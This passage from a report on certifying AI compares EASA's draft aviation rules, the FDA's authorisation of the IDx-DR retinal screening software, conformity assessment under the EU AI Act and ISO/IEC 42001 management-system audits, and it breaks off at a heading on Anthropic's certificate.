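As the requirement moves towards a rule, its wording also makes compliance easier to inspect. In its September 2026 account of the framework, EASA expects evidence that includes "controls for data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness". An inspector can ask to see a control, such as a written procedure for choosing airports and the records that show engineers followed it. This makes different inspectors more likely to reach the same verdict. But a company can keep excellent records of how it chose its data and still have too few landings at dusk, so inspectors need the measured coverage as well as the records.

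The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), AI that learns from data through supervised or unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as an image with the runway already marked, while unsupervised learning involves finding patterns in data without such answers.

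EASA announced a three-month consultation, but its consultation list gives 10 March 2026 as the closing date, four months after publication. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems. Pilots who must supervise a system at Level 2 need to know when to distrust it. Public comment gives them a formal way to raise this, which they did not have when EASA and Daedalean wrote their reports.

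The proposal also covers only half of the planned work. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02 and divide it into four subtasks. The first two produce a general framework and the accompanying means of compliance and guidance. The other two adapt the rules for particular fields of aviation. The terms of reference list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks for amendment, from aircraft design and drones to pilot licensing and ground handling. EASA can adopt specifications and means of compliance itself, but to change the regulations it has to send an opinion to the European Commission, so those changes will probably take longer.

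EASA promised a second proposal, on these fields, for 2026, but it appears to have been still outstanding at the start of December. It was not in EASA's consultation list on 26 July, and the agency's September conference paper mentions only the first proposal. The newest entries in the list, with starting dates up to 1 December, concern fire-resistant materials and large aeroplanes. EASA still described the first as a proposal in September, and there is no sign of a final decision since then. The delay does not necessarily mean that the project is in trouble, since Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for this phase of the agency's work.

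### The industry standard

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and the American body SAE International are jointly writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. Engineers from Airbus and Thales chair EUROCAE's working group.

The standard would describe the process engineers could follow to meet EASA's objectives. If both EASA and the FAA accepted it, a manufacturer could prepare much of its evidence once for both. Each authority would have to accept it separately, possibly with conditions.

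EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment on 1 August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September. Open consultation usually comes late in a standard's development, but the publication date has kept shifting. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. All the group's targets fall on the last day of June or December, so they are probably rough planning dates. At the start of December, the standard could still appear on time, but a company could not yet rely on it. The supporting information and worked use cases have a target of 30 June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

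The draft's title also changed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". By October 2026 it was "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". The new title drops certification approval, which only an authority can give, so it describes more accurately what an industry standard can offer. It also replaces AI with the narrower term machine learning.

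### General guidance or individual applications first

EASA began with a general framework and will later adapt it to particular fields. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is more incremental, starting with lower-risk applications and using experience with them to inform later policy. When existing rules do not adequately cover a new kind of design, the FAA can also write special conditions that apply only to that design.

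The case for EASA's order is especially strong for training data, because developers collect it early and repeating the work is expensive. If a manufacturer learns only at the end that the authority wants more data from landings at dusk, it has to fly more, retrain the network and repeat its tests. General guidance lets the manufacturer plan for such requirements before it collects the data. It also gives competitors the same starting point and lets pilots and other outsiders comment before the authority commits to a particular product.

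An authority that starts with individual applications can base its demands on evidence that manufacturers have been able to produce. It can also begin where a mistake would do little harm. General guidance can require coverage of the whole domain, but it cannot specify in advance whether a landing camera needs 100 cells or 1,000, because people learn that by working on landing cameras. But the first applicant has to negotiate without knowing what will be enough, and later applicants may not learn what the authority agreed to, because much of a certification project is confidential.

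The two agencies differ less in practice than this contrast implies. EASA used Daedalean's landing and traffic systems as examples when developing its general ideas, and it too proposes special conditions for individual designs. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first AI applications might be systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. Both could reach an authority before the general rules are final.

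The best order probably depends on the requirement. Data must be representative for the same reason in every application, so an authority can state that requirement early and in general terms. How much coverage is enough depends on the product and on what happens when it fails, and the FAA's approach is likely to give better answers to that question.

### What the proposal leaves out

In June 2026 EASA published a draft of Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. NPA 2025-07 covers none of these, so a manufacturer that wants to use them has at most draft guidance and no proposed means of compliance. At Level 3, the person responsible may be far away or absent during the operation, so there may be nobody to correct the system if its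 guidance is wrong.

Reviewers also face different questions about data with each technique. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its actions determine which situations it meets, so the data change as it learns, and reviewers have no fixed training set to compare with the operating conditions. EUROCAE plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Symbolic AI uses facts and rules that people write. A reviewer can read the rules but has to check whether they cover every condition the aircraft may meet.

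Large language models, which learn from vast collections of text, are harder to certify. Their developers did not collect that text to represent any aircraft's operating conditions, and an aviation company that buys such a model usually cannot inspect it. EASA's announcement of the Issue 03 draft does not mention language models, but the agency listed them as an emerging technology for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026.

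## An AI eye-disease test: one trial as a paper and as grounds for authorisation

Europe's aviation rules for neural networks are still drafts, but the FDA has for years authorised medical devices that use such networks. In April 2018 it permitted the US company IDx to sell IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. The disease occurs when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if untreated. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also reading the image.

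The FDA relied mainly on a single trial for its clinical evidence, and the researchers also published that trial in a journal. Comparing the two uses shows how much an authority has to add to a good study before doctors may rely on the product.

### Ten clinics and 900 patients

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The software had to detect "more than mild" disease, the stage at which eye doctors recommend an evaluation for possible treatment.

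Each participant had two examinations. In the first, clinic staff took two photographs of each eye, and the software reported disease, no disease or insufficient image quality. The staff had never photographed eyes before and were given four hours of training. If three attempts failed, they dilated the participant's pupils and tried up to three more times. In the second, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's result, and their grade counted as the correct one.

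IDx paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations, so the design had to keep the company away from the results. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and held the images and results until the end. A second firm monitored and audited the clinics. Paul and colleagues recommend the same separation between development and testing for aircraft, and Daedalean's project lacked it.

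The researchers analysed 819 participants, after excluding eight who had not completed the procedures, 40 who had no grade from the reading centre, and 33 from whom the software could not get good enough images. Of the 198 people with more than mild disease, the software detected 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 without it, the software cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the researchers had started recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The main results, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for this change in recruitment.

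The software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, but in clinics it missed about 13 in 100 patients with the disease overall. Anyone who relied on the earlier laboratory study, in which an almost identical version reached 97% sensitivity on a set of images, would have expected it to miss three. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop. The Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, experienced photographers took the readers' pictures, and recruiting ordinary patients in advance left less room to select favourable cases.

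### What the trial had to rule out

In their abstract, the researchers report that the system exceeded thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. For the trial to succeed, however, the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers had planned for performance at the higher figures, taking account of what the FDA wanted.

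| | Value to rule out | Planned performance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The interval for specificity lies entirely above both thresholds. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial is strong evidence that the software detects more than 75% of cases but only weak evidence that it detects more than 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect at least 173 of 198 cases in about one trial in five.

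Abràmoff and colleagues also recalculated the results assuming that the software was wrong about all 40 participants without a grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but the trial would still have succeeded. Ten of the 33 people whose images the software rejected had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as missed gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%.

Nearly half of the participants the researchers couldn't analyse had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those they analysed. A clinic with many older patients with cataracts should therefore expect more failed tests than the headline 4%. Black participants made up 28% of the analysed group and 47% of the others. The researchers report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance in only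 about one in a thousand trials. Picking out one group afterwards makes that result look stronger than it is.

### What the FDA added

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, part of an online database of device decisions, reproduces the FDA's decision summary for the application (DEN180001). IDx applied on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted the request on 11 April. The journal published the trial on 28 August, more than four months later.

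Even if the article had come out first, IDx could not have used it as authorisation to sell the product. A journal's reviewers judge whether the conclusions follow from the data, but they don't examine the whole product or decide which patients shouldn't be tested with it.

The FDA first defined the intended use. Health care providers may use IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera. *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (Drug Discovery and Development, 2018), a reprint of the agency's announcement, lists people who should not have the test, including anyone with blurred vision, floaters or previous laser treatment of the eye. Most of the list repeats the trial's exclusions, but the FDA added pregnant women because the disease can progress very rapidly during pregnancy.

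In its warnings, the FDA also tells clinics to immediately retest patients who get no result or refer them to an eye care provider. If clinics comply, the ten people with disease whose images the software rejected would reach a specialist, so it is reasonable not to count them as missed. The FDA can give clinics this instruction, whereas a trial report can only describe what happened to those patients in the trial.

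Other warnings concern diseases the software doesn't look for. In the trial, it did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The researchers reported this as an incidental observation. The FDA required a warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should be checked for it separately.

IDx submitted evidence that is not in the article, including a software hazard analysis, cybersecurity measures and a repeatability study. In that study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave 23 of them the same answer every time.

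The decision summary also gives the figures a doctor needs when a result comes back. Among the patients the software flagged, 72.7% had the disease, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). Among those it cleared, 95.7% did not have it. The PPV depends on the sensitivity s, the specificity c and the share p of patients who have the disease:

PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The extra recruitment had raised p, the share of participants with more than mild disease, to about 24%. In a clinic where that share is 10%, the trial's main results give a PPV of about 51%, so almost half of the same software's referrals would be unnecessary.

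The FDA then had to judge whether missing about one case in eight was acceptable. It concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have had that year anyway. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the agency expected later screenings or routine eye examinations to find some of these cases.

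This reasoning is plausible but has two weak points. Two screenings in a row would miss fewer than 2% of cases if misses were independent, but the repeatability study suggests that they aren't, because the software nearly always gives the same person the same answer. A second screening therefore helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see. The routine eye examination is also a doubtful safeguard, since the argument for the product is that about half of people with diabetes don't have one every year.

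### Permission from the FDA and private certification

The FDA's decision also created a new legal category, retinal diagnostic software. It belongs to class II, the middle of the agency's three risk classes, and is subject to six "special controls", which eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out. The maker must:

- document the software on the basis of a hazard analysis
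- supply clinical data from realistic conditions of use, with confidence intervals
- provide a training programme for operators
- test how the training affects their performance
- write a protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- label the product with instructions, warnings and the trial results.

These controls are legally binding, unlike the agency's guidance. General controls apply to devices of every class and continue after sale. For example, the maker has to run a quality system, keep complaint files and report serious injuries.

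A private certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which a buyer may insist on, but it cannot make selling the product illegal. The FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A certifier also normally checks a product against existing requirements. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through De Novo, its route for novel devices of low to moderate risk, and so wrote the requirements for the category in the same decision that accepted the first product.

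Later makers benefit because they can seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the first applicant's evidence influences what everyone else must provide. The special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The FDA can therefore adapt its judgement to each product, but a buyer who knows only that a retinal test is authorised doesn't know how many cases it misses.

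### When the model changes

The trial tested one locked version of the software. A maker must normally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the evidence it needs depends on the change. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared an updated version in June 2022 after a retrospective study on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, almost the same as before. Reusing the data avoids recruiting hundreds of new patients and compares both versions on the same people. But if the developers had used those patients' images or results to improve the software, the new figures would be too favourable, the same weakness as in Daedalean's validation results.

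A new camera can require a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes one at eight clinics, for a version of the test that uses a handheld camera. The camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina.

Since December 2022, US law has also let a maker ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. (The EU AI Act similarly allows for changes planned in advance.) The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. Suppose the maker of a retinal test wants to add a second camera model.

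The first part describes the permitted changes. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test, so the plan would name the camera. It would also state whether every clinic gets the update, how often updates will come, and whether a person or the software makes them. The device must stay within its intended use, so the maker couldn't use the plan to start screening for glaucoma.

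The second part, the test protocol, describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update, and it sets the pass mark in advance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with the new camera might have to lie entirely above 80%. In a test on 200 people with the disease, the model would then pass if it detected 172 cases but fail if it detected 171.

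A pass means little if the maker can keep trying. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would pass this test by luck a little under 2% of the time. If the maker tested ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance of at least one passing would be about one in six. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter after each failure.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address the risks. The new camera might let more clinics offer screening, but its pictures might not show small lesions. The maker would then need to include enough patients with small lesions in the test, since a good average result could conceal the problem.

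The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and if it still finds problems with the plan, it may authorise the device without it. Once the agency has authorised both, the maker runs the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker records the evidence, updates the label and releases the version. A significant change that fails the test or departs from the protocol will probably need a new submission. The guidance's recommendations are non-binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be selling an illegal device.

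The FDA includes such a plan in the legal definition of one category of device. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* covers software that uses machine learning to produce measurements from radiological images.

These plans suit AI because makers can correct a weakness without waiting for another review. However, nobody at the FDA sees the test results before the new version is used on patients. The agency has judged the method, but the maker decides whether its own product has passed, which ISO calls first-party assessment. That seems reasonable for adding a second camera. It is harder to defend for software that retrains itself continuously, because mistakes could reach patients before anyone has reviewed the change. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it acknowledges that they are more complex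 and suggests that makers set firm limits on what the software may change.

### Performance in use

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. This figure measures adoption but not the system's accuracy in those clinics.

The test's accuracy in use is hard to measure because the clinics see only some of its errors. They refer patients with a positive result to eye doctors, who can identify the false alarms. But they tell patients with a negative result to return in 12 months, and nobody learns about a missed case unless that patient has an eye examination for another reason. A recall won't expose the missed cases either if nobody has noticed them.

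To find the cases the software misses, someone would have to give a full eye examination to a sample of patients it had cleared. In the trial, about 4% of cleared patients had the disease, so examining 1,000 would find roughly 43 missed cases. None of the six special controls requires such a study after sale. This is a serious gap, because cameras, staff and patients in ordinary clinics can differ from those in the trial.

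Companies continue to publish the trials they run before sale. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. At least one author is affiliated with AEYE Health, which makes the system. Three studies give more evidence than one, but they too measure performance under trial conditions.

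Ranking products by their trial results is also risky. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) gives 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for a third system, EyeArt. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87%, but the difference could come from the patients, the cameras or the way experts determined the correct answer, because IDx's own software lost about ten percentage points between the laboratory and the clinic. Only a test of both systems on the same patients would show whether EyeArt is better at finding disease.

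The manufacturer of IDx-DR has taken on contractual liability for the test's results in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to look for errors after sale, but it also has a reason not to publicise them.

### Generative AI

The FDA's guidance on change plans quotes the legal definition of a medical device, which depends on what the maker intends the product to do. With some statutory exceptions, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a device whatever technique it uses. The definition covers a language model that a company sells for diagnosing eye disease, but it doesn't automatically cover a general-purpose chatbot that some people ask about their eyes.

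The kind of evidence the FDA required for IDx-DR would be hard to produce for a language model. IDx-DR can give only three answers, so researchers can count how often each one is right. A language model can word its advice in countless ways, and one reply may contain both a correct diagnosis and a dangerous recommendation. The maker would have to restrict the model's answers or find a defensible way to score free text before anyone could calculate its sensitivity. If the maker builds on another firm's model, it also needs to know when that firm changes the model, because a change plan covers only changes the maker can specify and test in advance.

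## The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001: certifying a product or a management system

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device such as IDx-DR in the United States. The European Union (EU) has no equivalent agency for devices. Makers check their own products against EU law, and an outside assessor must also check many of the riskier ones. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends this approach to AI used in areas such as hiring, policing and education.

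An assessment under the Act covers one AI system and its intended use. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, whatever systems it makes. An outside body can issue a certificate under either, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that any particular product meets safety requirements.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) substantially amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the amended wording, but only the official text has legal force.

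### High-risk systems and the new dates

The Act applies its main safety requirements only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I and that product requires an outside assessment. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

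The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. They apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. As of December 2026, no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's assessment yet.

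A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys hiring software in 2029 may therefore get a product that neither its maker nor anyone else has assessed under the Act.

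For some products, the AI requirements will come from other laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group, so the warehouse vehicle that stops for pedestrians would be covered by the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add the AI requirements to that regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation is in the same group, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

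### Requirements and harmonised standards

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack. The Act doesn't set an appropriate error rate, and no single figure would suit both an exam-marking program and a lift.

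Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to make these general terms testable. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities initially assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This resembles the presumption attached to EASA's means of compliance. It applies only to those requirements, so following a standard on data quality wouldn't help a provider show that its system is secure.

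Article 42 adds a presumption of compliance that does not depend on following a standard. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting where it is meant to be used, authorities presume that the data meet the Act's requirement to account for that setting. A company that trained a CV-screening tool only on American applications could not rely on this presumption if the tool were intended for employers in France.

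If the standards organisations miss their deadline, the Commission can, under certain conditions, issue "common specifications" that carry the same presumption. Providers are less free to ignore these than to ignore a standard, because they must justify any alternative solution as at least equivalent.

### A hiring system that its provider assesses

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the example of a chain of sandwich shops that uses AI to screen job applicants' CVs. If the chain buys the program from a software company, that company is the provider and the chain is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

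Employment is one of the Annex III areas for which Article 43 of the Act prescribes "internal control", an assessment by the provider alone, whether or not harmonised standards exist. The provider verifies that its quality-management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the program complies too, and confirms that the documentation matches how it developed the program and will monitor it after sale.

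Suppose the company tests the program on past applications and finds that it rejects 6% of qualified applicants under 50 and 12% of those over 50. The Act requires the company to look for such bias, take measures against it and document the program's accuracy for the groups on which it will be used. But the Act sets no maximum gap between the groups' rejection rates. The company decides whether its measures are sufficient, and no outsider has to agree before the first shop uses the program.

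The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which Article 47 requires it to keep available for ten years. In the declaration, the provider identifies the system, states that it meets the requirements, and takes responsibility for that claim. The provider also registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE marking found on many products sold in Europe. Software can carry the marking in digital form, for example on a screen that users can easily reach.

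The CE mark on this hiring program would mean that its maker claims to have followed the law, which ISO calls a first-party declaration. It would not mean that a public authority had approved the program or that an independent laboratory had tested it.

The declaration still has legal force. Authorities can demand the documentation and act against a system that doesn't comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. Self-assessment also avoids a wait for outside assessors, who might know less about the system than the people who built it.

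Enforcement after sale works best when somebody can see the harm, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns the reason, so errors in hiring can go unnoticed for years. The Commission can require outside assessment for hiring and the other self-assessed areas. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough competent assessors.

### A biometric system that may need an outside assessor

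Suppose another company sells football stadiums a system that compares faces in the crowd with photographs of banned supporters, and that data-protection law permits its use. This is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk under point 1 of Annex III.

The provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the requirements. A notified body is an assessor that a national authority has designated and reported, or "notified", to the Commission. If no common specifications fill the gap, the provider must use a notified body when those standards don't exist or when it has applied only part of them. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

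The notified body first assesses the company's quality-management system, and then the documentation for the face-recognition system. It can access the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can ask for more evidence, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means.

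An outside assessor might look at how the system performs on a match day. Suppose 40,000 people attend, ten of whom are banned, and the system recognises 90% of the banned supporters and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about nine banned supporters and 40 innocent people for stewards to stop, so only 18% of its alerts will be correct. The provider could still truthfully advertise an error rate of one in a thousand. The assessor would have to consider whether the instructions and human oversight deal with these false alerts.

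If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. Under Article 44, the certificate is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and it can be extended after reassessment. The notified body also audits the quality-management system periodically and may test the product again. It must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system no longer complies and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

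The provider signs the declaration of conformity even when a notified body has issued a certificate. The main visible sign of the body's involvement is its identification number after the CE mark. A buyer can look up the number and ask for the certificate, because a product covered by several EU laws may carry the number of a body that assessed something other than the AI.

If the provider intends the same system for police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This keeps sensitive police work away from private assessors, but the authority that approved the system may later have to investigate it.

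For AI in products covered directly by Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's view that a toy or machine stays in the high-risk class even if its maker chooses self-assessment. A product can therefore be classed as high-risk without anyone outside the company having checked it.

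| System | Who assesses it before sale | What accompanies the CE mark | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring program | The provider | The provider's declaration | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | The declaration, plus a certificate and number if a notified body took part | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, no full set of standards or common specifications applied | A notified body, or an authority for police and immigration uses | The declaration, a certificate and the body's number | 2 December 2027 |
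| AI in a product such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the product's own law requires | The declaration, plus a certificate and number if a notified body took part | 2 August 2028 |

### When a system changes

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the software company adapts its hiring program to decide which existing employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the company must assess the program again.

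Retraining is harder to classify. Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The provider of a hiring program doesn't need outside review of these planned changes, whereas a medical device maker must have the FDA review its predetermined change control plan.

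If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether to reassess the system or issue a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system and decides alone whether a change is substantial, even though deciding that it is would create more work for the provider. This is probably a bigger weakness of internal control than the first assessment, because AI providers may update their systems many times a year.

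### Standards and assessors in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

The set of standards was probably still incomplete at the start of December 2026. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations develop them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the standards may settle questions that the legislators left open, such as how a provider should test for discrimination, and the answers will affect people who never see the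 committee's discussions.

While the standards are delayed, the hiring company can still assess its own program, but it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The face-recognition company has to use a notified body until standards or common specifications cover every requirement. After that, it can assess itself, so finishing the standards could reduce outside checking.

Notified bodies aren't ready either. National authorities must designate each one for particular kinds of AI, using a list of codes that became law only on 27 July 2026. A body that wanted to assess the stadium system would need the code for remote biometric identification, and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Authorities had probably made few such designations by December, if any, because the list was so new.

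Under a temporary arrangement, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices or lifts may also assess the AI in them, if their earlier designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The arrangement doesn't help providers of stand-alone biometric systems, who have just under a year from December 2026 to find a designated body and pass its assessment.

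### General-purpose models: duties without a certificate

A language model that can write code, answer medical questions and sort job applications has no single intended use. The Act therefore regulates general-purpose models separately. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

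Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that don't sign the code have to show the Commission another adequate method. The European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity. The Commission assesses only whether the code itself is adequate, so a buyer can't use that assessment to judge whether a particular signatory's model is safe.

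The Act doesn't require a conformity assessment or a CE mark for the model itself, and it doesn't provide for a safety certificate. This is most likely because an assessor needs to know what a system is for before deciding whether it is accurate or safe enough. An error rate that is harmless in answers about films could be unacceptable in a hospital. Many systemic risks, such as help with a cyberattack, also have no agreed limit against which an assessor could pass or fail a model.

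This leaves a gap, because a fault in one model can affect thousands of products. The Act deals with this partly by placing duties on the companies that build on the model. If the hiring company uses another firm's language model, it still has to assess the finished program. It also needs a written agreement with its supplier on information, technical access and other help, which should include notice of model updates.

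Frontier developers can also sell high-risk systems built on their own models. In most such cases, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system. If a biometric system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body. The resulting certificate would cover the biometric system but not the underlying model's other uses.

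### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

ISO/IEC 42001 can apply to a frontier developer because an organisation can be certified without first defining what its models are for. A company that develops, supplies or uses AI sets up a management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to decide what to build and how to respond when something goes wrong.

The company first decides whether the management system will cover the whole business or one part of it. It then assesses its AI risks, considers how its systems could affect individuals and society, and selects measures to control the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, records of system use and ways to report concerns. In a Statement of Applicability, the company states which controls it uses and why it has left out any others.

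The certifier audits the management system in two stages, under the general certification rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents and check whether the company is ready for stage 2. They would ask, for example, whether it has carried out an internal audit and whether senior managers have reviewed the results.

In stage 2, auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. An auditor might choose a recent model release and ask for the impact assessment, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. If managers approved it before the tests were finished, the auditor records a nonconformity. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can be certified, and someone who did not take part in the audit makes the certification decision.

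A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before renewal.

Auditors examine only a sample of records. Suppose a company changed its models 400 times in a year and skipped a required safety review for 20 of those changes. An auditor who picks 20 of the 400 records at random has about a 35% chance of missing every violation. A good auditor lowers that chance by choosing riskier changes and following up on anything odd. But even perfect records wouldn't show how often the model fails.

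ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. They must use auditors who understand AI and allow enough time for each audit. An auditor who knows only information security could confirm that a company had stored its test data safely but miss that developers had also trained the model on them. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against the standard, which makes it harder for certifiers to sell certificates without a proper audit.

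### Anthropic's certificate

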